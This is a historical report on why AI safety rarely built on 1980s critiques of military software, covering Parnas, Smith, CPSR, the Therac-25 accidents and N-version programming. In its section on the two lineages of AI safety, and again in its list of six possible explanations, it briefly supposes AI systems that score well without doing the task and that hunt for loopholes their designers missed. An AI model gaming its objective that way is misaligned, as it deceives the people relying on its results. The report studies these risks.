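# Why AI safety rarely drew on the 1980s critiques of military computing

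## The 1980s software critics and the two origins of AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. It took shape after 2000. About twenty years earlier, American computer scientists had argued, publicly and in detail, that automated systems could cause a catastrophe. They were writing about the software in nuclear weapons and missile defences, and they held that nobody could make it trustworthy. This report calls them the reliability critics. People who work on AI safety seldom cite them.

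The reliability critics' work was easy to find. David Parnas (1985) published *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* first in American Scientist and then in Communications of the ACM, a leading magazine of the computing profession. The New York Times (1985) covered his resignation from a Pentagon panel. Lin (1985) warned in Scientific American, in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, that reliable software for the job might be impossible.

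The critics' worries were related to those of AI safety. Much of AI safety is about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) mostly explains why a computer can meet its written requirements and still not do what its designers intended.

One exception to AI safety's neglect of these critiques is *The Moonrise Problem*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that opens with a long quotation from Smith. It then sketches what one would have to prove about an AI-based warning system to know that it could handle events nobody had planned for. It ends by thanking two people for introducing its author to Smith's paper, so the paper was probably not standard reading on the forum, though a single acknowledgement is weak evidence.

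### CPSR and the two military programmes

Many of the reliability critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It began in 1981 as a mailing list on which some researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center discussed nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs the group's first decade from archives and interviews. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit in early 1983, with Smith as its first president. It borrowed its system of local chapters and its idea of how a profession might oppose nuclear war from Physicians for Social Responsibility.

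Members disagreed about what kind of objection to raise. Lucy Suchman, another early leader, often raised the question of whether to call military computing wrong or merely unworkable. Smith wanted CPSR to stick to technical arguments about the limits of computers, and it mostly did. Engineers who had no quarrel with the military could agree with these arguments. Parnas, for example, had consulted for the Navy for years and had no objection to weapons as such. The disadvantage was that better machines could refute the claim that a machine wouldn't work, but not a moral objection to it.

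CPSR directed its criticism at two programmes. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

That October the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of American computer science, published the plan for its Strategic Computing Initiative. The plan set aside $600 million over five years, a good part of it for AI in weapons: a vehicle that drove itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA's planners also expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in missile defence, because people would be too slow. The Associated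 Press reported in April 1984 that when Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility of the president making a mistake, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied that technology might make a mistake impossible.

### Why testing could not settle the matter

Parnas had done software research for more than twenty years, including eight on real-time software for military aircraft, when he joined the SDI organisation's panel on battle-management computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter.

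His argument starts with older kinds of engineering. A bridge designer works with continuous functions, which means that a slightly heavier load bends the bridge only slightly more. An engineer who has tested loads of ten and eleven tonnes therefore knows a good deal about ten and a half. Digital devices lack this property, because a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output, but the early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one small circuit exhaustively.

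Software has far more states than the irregular parts of a chip. These states follow no repeating pattern, and nothing guarantees that two neighbouring cases behave alike. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need around 40 trillion years to check them all.

Parnas said that software becomes good enough to use through trial and error. Programmers don't expect to be right the first time. They release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to tolerate, and then users find more. The military also relied on trial and error. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

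SDI's designers would have had none of this. They could not test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that war would last about an hour, leaving no time to correct the software. The enemy would choose the decoys and decide which sensors and communication links to destroy, so the designers could not describe the worst case. Parnas had seen programs keep working through partial failures, but only under four conditions, none of which SDI met: engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, those failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

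Parnas concluded that people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. He denied that anybody could have good reason to count on the software, even if it might have worked when needed, and a country can't treat nuclear missiles as obsolete unless it can count on its defence against them.

A much smaller system later failed in roughly the way he described. Slayton (2020) recounts in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers originally designed the Patriot missile-defence system to shoot down aircraft, and that it used to run for a few hours at a stretch. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against missiles and ran it for days without a restart, which exposed a timing error in the software. On 25 February, the system missed a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The corrected software arrived the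 next day.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Even if nobody can test all of a program's states, people may be able to reason about them. Program verification attempts to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues against Parnas and CPSR that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified.

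That is true within limits, and Smith's paper is about those limits. He wrote it for a physicians' congress that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned, and he began with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers on duty doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers hadn't considered.

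To explain what a proof can show, Smith distinguished the program, the world, and a model that stands between them. Designers cannot write a program about the world in all its detail, so they build a model that includes what they think matters, such as missiles, speeds and headings, and leaves out the rest. They then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world, and Smith pointed out that no theory of the relation between model and world existed. Even a flawless proof would not have prevented the false alarm that the rising moon caused at Thule.

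He gave the small example of a program that factors numbers. The specification is that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. You write the program, prove that it meets the specification and try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but you forgot to rule out 1 and the number itself, so the program will always return those. You add that neither A nor B may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

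The mistake here is obvious because you already know the factors of 14. In a missile-warning system, the equivalent mistake is a false alarm, or worse. Smith thought it close to immoral to call what such proofs establish "correctness", and proposed "relative consistency" instead. He still thought the proofs were useful, because writing one forces people to spell out their assumptions and exposes many bugs.

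Parnas reached much the same conclusion from practical experience. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while Smith cited an estimate of at least ten million lines for SDI. But Parnas was more concerned that nobody had a specification to prove the SDI software against, and that a formal one, if somebody wrote it, might be wrong or incomplete. McCarthy's point applies to the size of programs, where he could reasonably expect progress, but better proof tools would not fix a specification that left out something like the moon.

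The critics did not speak for the whole profession. The Eastport Study Group, a panel from industry, government and universities appointed by the SDI organisation, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the computing resources and battle-management software were within reach.

### Artificial intelligence and the unexpected

DARPA's planners believed that battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for computers with rigid logic, and that AI would supply the flexibility both lacked. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied for CPSR in June 1984 with *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*. They accepted that AI was a powerful new technology but denied that it could be relied on in situations its designers had not foreseen. The magazine *Cybernetic* printed the statement in full in 1985, and a version also ran in the Bulletin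 of the Atomic Scientists.

The AI they had in mind was the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. To build one, a programmer first divides the subject into categories and then writes rules about them. The rules can combine more freely than the steps of an ordinary program, which makes the system flexible, but the categories are fixed. If something fits none of them, the program can't detect this and puts it in one anyway, much as the warning system at Thule classified the moon as missiles. A person can draw on anything they know, such as where Khrushchev is that week, and nobody can list in advance which knowledge will matter.

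Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were not reassured by the idea that people could overrule the machine. A capable operator and a capable machine can work badly together, they wrote, and they gave the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the best-known case. Nobody yet knew how to design large systems in which people and machines worked together dependably, least of all in the fear and confusion of a war. They concluded that AI should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

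The step about fixed categories is the weak point. It describes the AI of 1984 well enough, but a system that learns from data can form categories that no programmer wrote down. The three authors called the limit "fundamental", and an argument about hand-written rules can't support that claim. Their other argument applies more widely. Designers build their simulators from the same understanding of the problem that went into the system, so a simulated test includes only situations that somebody anticipated. This is a problem for any machine whose first real use is also its most dangerous, however it works inside.

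### How a false alarm could become a war

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Alan Borning (1987) tried to lay out the many steps between a computer error and a nuclear war. Borning was a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR.

He began with an actual fault. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. About a hundred bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The officers in charge noticed that the numbers made no sense and that different command posts had different readings, and they called off the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The cause was a single failed chip. To check that the lines were working, a computer constantly sent messages in the same format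 as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced the zero with random digits. The designers had left out even the standard checks for garbled data.

Borning judged that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. People had a few minutes to think, and the rules required radar to confirm the satellite reports. But he worried about how those protections would hold up in a crisis.

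The Soviet Union can see American preparations and may raise its own alert in response, so the two arsenals start to behave like one connected system. Officers who expect an attack are slower to suspect a computer error. Unrelated events can also look like a pattern. One night in 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. The jets were swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations. Shorter missile flight times would make all of this worse. American missiles in Europe could reach the Soviet Union in twelve minutes or less. Missiles on both sides were also becoming accurate enough to threaten the other's silos and command centres, which gave both countries a reason to consider launch-on-warning, the policy of firing before the incoming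 warheads land. Nobody had ever tested the two warning systems with both sides on high alert, or could do so safely.

The things that prevented disaster in June 1980 would therefore all weaken together, when people most needed them. Borning said he could not prove that a failure would happen. He argued that there was considerable doubt about whether engineers could make these systems reliable enough, and that with so much at stake, this doubt was reason enough not to depend on them.

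### Reliability is not safety

Borning noticed that "reliability" had several meanings in this debate. It could mean that a machine keeps running, that it does what people intended, or even that it does what they should have intended. Engineers distinguish reliability, the probability that a component or system meets its specification for a given time, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses.

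A traffic light shows the difference. Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble at one because the crossing road's light turned green when the tractor was only halfway over. Suppose the junction is 12 metres wide. The designers assume that traffic moves at 5 metres per second or faster, so a vehicle that enters at the last moment clears the junction within 2.4 seconds. For safety, they specify a wait of 3 seconds between red on one road and green on the other. The timer is accurate, the bulbs never fail and the program follows the specification for ten years. Then a tractor enters at 2 metres per second just before its light turns red. Three seconds later it has gone only 6 metres, the crossing road's light turns green, and a lorry drives into the tractor.

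Every component worked and the controller was perfectly reliable, but the junction was unsafe. Verification checks the program against its specification, so it would have revealed no fault. Validation checks the specification against the job it is meant to do, and somebody doing that might have asked what else uses the road. The same controller would be safe on a road closed to slow vehicles, so safety is a property of the lights, the road and the traffic together, not of the controller. Conversely, a traffic light that keeps breaking down and showing red in every direction is unreliable, but it rarely kills anyone.

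The same thing happens with larger machines. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman recount that the 1965 power cut, which blacked out some 80,000 square miles of the north-eastern United States, began when a protective relay in Ontario worked exactly as designed.

A dispute over launch-on-warning raised the same issue. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system that would launch about fifty missiles on satellite warning alone if American submarines ever became vulnerable. He calculated the chance that random electrical noise would imitate the launch code, and found that even at a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it beside the point, because the calculation covered only one safeguard. Garwin's plan also dropped the requirement that two kinds of sensor agree, and it did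 not address what Soviet commanders might do on seeing fifty missiles headed towards them, whether or not the warheads were armed.

### The two lines of AI safety

AI safety has two origins, both separate from this work. The older is the rationalist lineage, which began with futurist writing of the 1980s and 1990s, some of it about machines that would overtake human intelligence. It continued through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI that opened in 2009. People in this lineage mainly fear a machine far more capable than humans, with goals that differ from theirs. Such a machine would be dangerous because of its competence, even if it worked perfectly.

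The machine learning lineage dates from around 2015, when researchers who built learning systems at universities and companies began to study the accidents those systems might cause. In machine learning, a programmer writes a training procedure and an objective, and training produces the behaviour. This can go wrong in ways that researchers can study by experiment. A system may find a way to score well without doing the task. It may also fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which it was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The moon over Thule would be an example of distribution shift if the radar's software had learned from data. The two lineages have since come to share many people and ideas.

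### Six possible explanations

Perhaps neither line built on the reliability critics simply because the founders of AI safety didn't know their work. They may never have come across it, or may have known of it only as an old dispute about SDI, popularly called Star Wars. The dispute did continue to be discussed, since Bowyer (2002) describes a teaching module on it for computing students, from first-years to seniors. If ignorance is the explanation, the early writings on AI safety should show no sign of the critics or of the engineering they drew on.

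Considered rejection would mean that somebody had read the critics' work, or the wider literature on safety-critical systems (those whose failure can kill people, such as flight control), and decided that it didn't apply. A decision like that tends to leave traces, such as a literature review, an interview or a stated reason.

The two groups may also have been talking about different kinds of machine. Smith's factoring program returned 1 and 14 because its author had overlooked something, not because it was searching for a loophole. A capable AI system might search for one, and might keep searching after its designers had closed the first. Methods for catching oversights may be little use against that. For this explanation to hold, though, the difference must be real and must also have led people to leave the older work alone.

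A more mundane possible explanation is the loss of an organisation. CPSR turned to other causes when the Cold War ended and dissolved in 2013, so by the time AI safety was growing quickly, there may have been nobody whose job was to pass the arguments on.

Politics could also have kept the groups apart. Some of CPSR's members had roots in the anti-war movement, and it became known for opposing a Republican president's favourite weapons programme. Parnas insisted that his objections were not ideological, but readers outside the peace movement may have seen the whole literature as disarmament advocacy. This explanation works only if people in AI safety knew of the critics and avoided them because of their political associations.

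The last possible explanation is funding. The military was the main funder of American computer science in the 1980s, so the critics were attacking their own profession's largest source of income. AI safety later drew much of its support from technology entrepreneurs and philanthropic foundations, and funders can influence whom researchers meet and which problems they work on.

These explanations can overlap. For instance, some researchers may not have known about the critiques because CPSR had ended. But nobody can reject work they have never heard of, so ignorance and considered rejection cannot both apply to the same researcher. What that person read, and when, can show which one does.

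## How the reliability critique lost its organisation, 1989 to 2013

CPSR was at its largest in 1988 and 1989, with 3,100 dues-paying members in 21 chapters. Finn and DuPont give 2,100 members for 1991 and 1,800 for 1995, the latter about 42 per cent below the peak. Computers were spreading into homes and offices in those years, so people had probably not simply lost interest in how computers affected society.

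### Peace and an empty bank account

The most obvious cause was the end of the Cold War. CPSR had warned that computers might start a nuclear war by accident, and people now worried much less about nuclear war of any kind, even though the missiles and warning systems were still in place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe, back from six minutes to midnight to ten in April 1990, and to seventeen in 1991.

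At about the same time, the foundations that had supported CPSR's early work stopped giving. Eric Roberts, then its secretary, said 1989 brought its most serious fiscal crisis since its founding. CPSR was at risk of being unable to pay its staff, and when its executive director, Gary Chapman, announced that he was leaving, it could not afford to replace him straight away.

CPSR's leaders considered whether to keep to the original programme, which they called "risk and reliability", take up several subjects, or shut down. Members had already been taking up other subjects for years. In 1983, one wrote to the newsletter to complain of a drift away from the nuclear issue. Local chapters chose their own projects, and by the late 1980s these included working conditions, pollution from chip factories and police databases. Some of this work applied the original reliability argument to other systems.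 When the FBI planned to upgrade its national crime database, CPSR objected that the system was too unreliable and could produce false matches, and that it would invade privacy. The FBI dropped a proposal to use the database to track people who had not been charged with any crime.

In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new group set up to defend civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 as one of its first acts. The EFF's founders were Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus; John Gilmore, a libertarian programmer; and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor contributed to the gift, which was the largest CPSR ever received. The EFF earmarked it for work on civil liberties. Finn and DuPont think it probably saved CPSR from financial collapse.

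CPSR took up civil liberties almost by accident. In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and happened to receive good articles on the subject, though few members were excited by it. After the gift, civil liberties became CPSR's main subject. The autumn 1990 newsletter hardly mentioned the old topics, but ran a long essay by Barlow about hackers and reprinted the EFF's mission statement.

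The EFF's gift does not fully explain CPSR's change of agenda. CPSR's members had begun to move away from the issue of nuclear weapons well before the gift, and CPSR publicly attacked Lotus Marketplace, a database of households and businesses from the company Kapor had founded. But the EFF was willing to pay for work on civil liberties, and no funder offered comparable support for criticism of military software.

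### The dispute of 1991

CPSR's leaders held a retreat in February 1991 to decide what the organisation was for, and members sent in their views beforehand. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to "revitalize and refocus" the Reliability and Risk programme. He thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in the computers in critical systems, especially military ones.

Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former president of CPSR, thought the focus on civil liberties was a mistake. He wrote that lawyers were producing most of that work and that their arguments were legal and social, not technical. He didn't feel that his own professional knowledge had much to do with it, and he believed the same was true of most members. Ornstein agreed that expertise in computing did not qualify CPSR to comment on most of these problems. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR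 into one organisation for civil liberties and another for left-wing computer professionals.

Their objection followed from Smith's policy of sticking to technical arguments. The policy had won CPSR allies in the 1980s, but it left the organisation with little to say as a body of experts once people had lost interest in its main technical subject.

Johnson dated his statement 5 February, twenty days before the Patriot failure at Dhahran. The failure was very strong evidence for his side, but the Reliability and Risk programme never regained its old place.

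Meanwhile, CPSR's Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, lobbied officials directly on civil liberties, often successfully. The founders had meant CPSR to educate the public, and its early guidelines had ruled out lobbying for particular laws. The civil liberties work also produced CPSR's lasting institutions. In 1991 CPSR launched the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, which ran until 2015, and won a small grant to organise the first meeting of the campaign group Privacy International. In 1994 it co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) with another non-profit. Rotenberg led EPIC, which still campaigns on privacy.

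CPSR also did much to bring participatory design to the United States. This began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as a labour practice in which the people who will have to use a system help to design it, and later became a common technique in design research. It overlaps with the critics' worry about what designers leave out, since a nurse or a machinist may know things about the job that a programmer might not think to ask about. But neither the designers nor the privacy campaigners continued the argument about software in weapons.

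The EFF's money had run out by 1994, and CPSR continued with a shrinking membership. Doug Schuler, one of its leading figures, announced its dissolution in May 2013. In his notice, on the Public Sphere Project's page *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, he wrote that membership organisations were declining everywhere and that hundreds of other groups now worked on the misuse of information technology. He thought CPSR's original concern with AI in battle management and launch-on-warning was "probably still pertinent".

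CPSR still existed when MIRI and LessWrong began, so its closure doesn't explain why early AI safety ignored the reliability critics. By about 1991, however, CPSR was no longer committed to the reliability argument. Anyone in early AI safety who had looked it up would have found an organisation known mostly for its work on privacy.

### Peter Neumann's mailing list

The technical half of the critique lasted much longer, but in other places, including a mailing list that began as a compromise over SDI. Some council members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, wanted the society to declare publicly that SDI was too risky. Others disliked the idea, and in 1985 the ACM instead started the mailing list as a forum on the risks of computers, moderated by Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI.

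The RISKS Forum covered the same subjects as CPSR from the start. According to Neumann's (1986) index to the first volume, in *RISKS-1.46*, the first issue, of 1 August 1985, had items on Strategic Computing, on Parnas and SDI, and on Lin's article about missile-defence software. When CPSR dissolved, Neumann called it "a major player in activities related to RISKS", in a comment reposted as *a bit ot and a bit of an eugology cribbed from comp.risks*.

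For 41 years, Neumann edited reports of computer failures that readers sent in, adding remarks and puns. He also curated more than 250 "Inside Risks" columns in Communications of the ACM, according to the ACM's obituary, quoted in *RIP PGN (1932-2026) (Multics, RISKS)*. The New York Times' *Peter G. Neumann, Who Warned of Computer Security Risks, Dies at 93* (2026) reports that RISKS ran to 3,195 issues and had a following of hundreds of thousands.

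The critics' subject therefore remained in view, and the loss of CPSR cannot fully explain why people in AI safety didn't know about it. But the RISKS mailing list was a poor substitute for an organisation. At its best, CPSR had read the government's plans, agreed on a position and sent people out to argue for it. RISKS gave its readers a steady supply of reports of failures, but nobody was responsible for working out what those failures implied for a new technology or telling the people who were building it.

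The reliability critics had some early contact with AI research. In the second issue, Neumann's *RISKS-1.2* (1985), McCarthy and Parnas contributed to a discussion of SDI, and another reader wrote about the risks of using AI in diagnosis.

### What went wrong with the Therac-25

Other people who worried about software moved into the engineering of dangerous machines. The best-known example of their work, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and American and Canadian government files to reconstruct accidents with a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Nancy Leveson was a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and Clark Turner was her doctoral student and a lawyer.

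Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the effects, including one who already had terminal cancer, and a fourth lost a breast and the use of her arm.

The Therac-25 treated tumours near the surface by spreading a beam of electrons over the area. For deeper tumours, it fired a far stronger beam at a target that converted the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and the danger was that the strong beam would come on with the wrong equipment in place. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that a single programmer had written over several years, partly by reusing code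 from the older machines.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She often made this mistake, and she quickly moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time one part of the program did not register changes. That part kept the beam settings for X-rays while another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The screen showed that the beam was ready.

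The operator started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain. The beam had overwhelmed the detectors, so the display showed that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine often paused for no serious reason, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

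AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner report that the engineers told the hospital an overdose was impossible and that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had already investigated one in Ontario. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the steps with the operator and practised typing until he was fast enough to produce the error at will.

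The last accident, at Yakima in Washington State, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a stored number was not zero. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran this routine hundreds of times and added one to the number on every pass. But it kept the number in a single byte, which can't hold anything above 255, so on every 256th pass the number rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. If an operator pressed "set" at that moment, the full beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. Passes 255 and 257 were harmless, which illustrates Parnas's point that neighbouring cases in software need not behave alike.

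### From a reason to refuse to a way of building

AECL could fix each of these faults with a small change to the program. Leveson and Turner thought it was a mistake to focus on individual faults, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". Their best evidence was the Therac-20, which contained the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew on that machine whenever a new class of students started using it, because beginners made odd mistakes and corrected them in odd ways. The hardware stopped the beam each time, and nobody was hurt.

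They put much of the blame on misplaced confidence. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet it gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without justification. After the Ontario accident, the company modified the switches that detected the turntable's position, though it could not show that a switch had failed. It then announced that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that this figure was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose when an earlier patient developed strange burns.

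Leveson and Turner also wrote that coding errors like these were unusual, and that most accidents involving computers came from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions nobody had thought to include. This is very close to Smith's argument about the moon over Thule. Parnas had argued against depending on SDI at all, but Leveson and Turner instead thought that nobody should trust the software alone and that engineers should build a machine that stays safe when the software is wrong.

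Both conclusions make sense for the machines they concern. A radiation machine is safe once it shuts off, so a simple circuit can protect the patient from almost any error in the program. A missile defence has no such safe state during an attack, because shutting off would let the missiles through. The engineering approach works best where a safe state exists and something simpler than the software can force the machine into it.

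Safety engineering was also a much easier career than CPSR's kind of advocacy. *Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures* (Shilton, Finn and DuPont, 2021) lists professional risk among the main difficulties of that advocacy, along with raising money and keeping volunteers focused, whereas safety engineers had customers. When the Therac-25 study appeared, Leveson held a professorship named after Boeing, edited *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* and advised companies and governments around the world.

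They also had regulators who could force a manufacturer to act. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in February 1987 and wanted hardware to confirm the turntable's position before the beam could come on. AECL revised its repair plan five times before it was final. It also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, independently of the software. Leveson and Turner also give much credit to the hospitals, whose physicists had found the faults, formed a users' group and pressed for changes the company had not offered.

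Civil aviation developed a more formal system. DO-178B, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 1992, divides aircraft software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. Each higher level requires more checking, and at the highest, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, tests must exercise the program's logic in great detail. Developers satisfy the regulator mainly with evidence that they have done this work, because it is so hard to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing.

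None of this gave AI researchers much reason to pay attention. Few of their programs in the 1990s controlled anything that could kill, and no regulator had to approve them. The researchers also had their own professional societies and conferences. Neumann's columns appeared in the ACM's magazine and Leveson's study in one from the IEEE, the engineers' society, while much of the important work in AI appeared at meetings that neither body ran. Some AI researchers surely read both magazines, so this separation doesn't show that the field was completely ignorant of the critique, but it does mean that somebody could have a whole career in machine learning without meeting a safety engineer.

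### Calls to start again

In 2024 Moshe Vardi, a former editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, urged computer scientists to resume CPSR's work on social responsibility. He was responding to a survey in which thousands of AI researchers had expressed concern about misinformation, authoritarian control and human extinction. Vardi thought their field was too fragmented to act on these concerns, because its members were spread over several professional societies and divided between universities and companies. He wanted one of the societies to bring the field together to discuss where AI was going. At least one former member of CPSR offered to help restart the organisation.

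No such organisation seems to have formed by December 2026. Neumann, the RISKS Forum's moderator, sent his last issue on 12 April 2026 and died in May, aged 93. In August the list's owners told readers, in a message archived at *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*, that some of his friends and fellow researchers were looking for a way to carry on.

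## Software failure in the futurist writing behind AI safety, 1986 to 2008

While the reliability critics were losing their organisation, other writers were worrying about machines that did not yet exist. K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, published *Engines of Creation* in the spring of 1986, less than a year after Parnas left the SDI panel. The book popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute at the same time. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute aimed to secure the benefits of such technologies while avoiding harm from carelessness, malice or unintended consequences. Drexler later worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, so his career directly connects 1980s futurism to AI safety.

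### Drexler on trustworthy systems

Drexler imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. If some copied themselves without limit, they might destroy most life on Earth within days. He concluded that certain kinds of accident must never happen, even once. Parnas had made a similar point about SDI, whose programmers would have had no chance to learn from a first failure.

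Drexler was much more hopeful than Parnas that engineers could build trustworthy systems. He thought they could do it mainly through redundancy, where a spare takes over if a part breaks. Identical spares don't protect against a design flaw, because they all share it, so Drexler also recommended design diversity, in which engineers produce several different designs for the same job and hope that each has different flaws.

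Most of the benefit of running three programs and taking the majority answer depends on the programs failing independently. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand. The majority is wrong only when at least two programs fail together, which happens on about three inputs in a million if the failures are independent. If half of each program's failures come on inputs where all three fail, the majority is wrong on at least 500 inputs in a million.

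Drexler also discussed missile defence. His main objection to the systems then under development was that a weapon able to shoot down missiles can usually shoot down the other side's defences too, so each country has reason to fear the other's system. This objection had little to do with software. He preferred what he called active shields, automatic defences that would be of little use for attack. Some of these would protect the living world from runaway assemblers, much as an immune system protects a body.

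An active shield would have faced most of the difficulties Parnas saw in SDI. It would have had to recognise attackers its designers had never seen, perhaps with very little time to correct it. Drexler proposed sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, which would have helped, but a laboratory can only test a shield against threats somebody has thought to build.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

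The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* studied N-version programming, the software form of design diversity, in which several teams write programs from one specification and the programs vote. Leveson later investigated the Therac-25.

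Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, each working alone, write 27 versions of a missile-defence program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They ran every version on a million test inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

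*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) explained why programs written by different people failed on the same inputs. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made equivalent mistakes there. Some inputs were also awkward in several ways, so programs with quite different mistakes failed on them.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that nobody can simply assume that versions fail independently and multiply their failure probabilities, which is the step that makes redundancy look so powerful in calculations. It doesn't show that a second design is useless, and its exact numbers don't carry over to other software because it covered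 one small program written by students.

Knight and Leveson presented the result in July 1985 and published the longer paper in January 1986, so it may have come too late for Drexler's book. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so easy to write that people are again trying many versions of a program written from the same specification. Programs from one model, or from models with similar training, may well share mistakes for the same reason the students' programs did.

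Even if failures were independent, voting would still be limited by the specification that every version follows. If three teams had written the software at Thule from a specification that left out the moon, all three programs would probably have reported missiles.

### Bill Joy's reason for fear

In April 2000, Wired published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000). Joy had written much of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. He wrote that his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil told him that technical progress was accelerating and that humans were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, partly because the software he knew was so fragile. He could no longer dismiss the idea once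 he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030.

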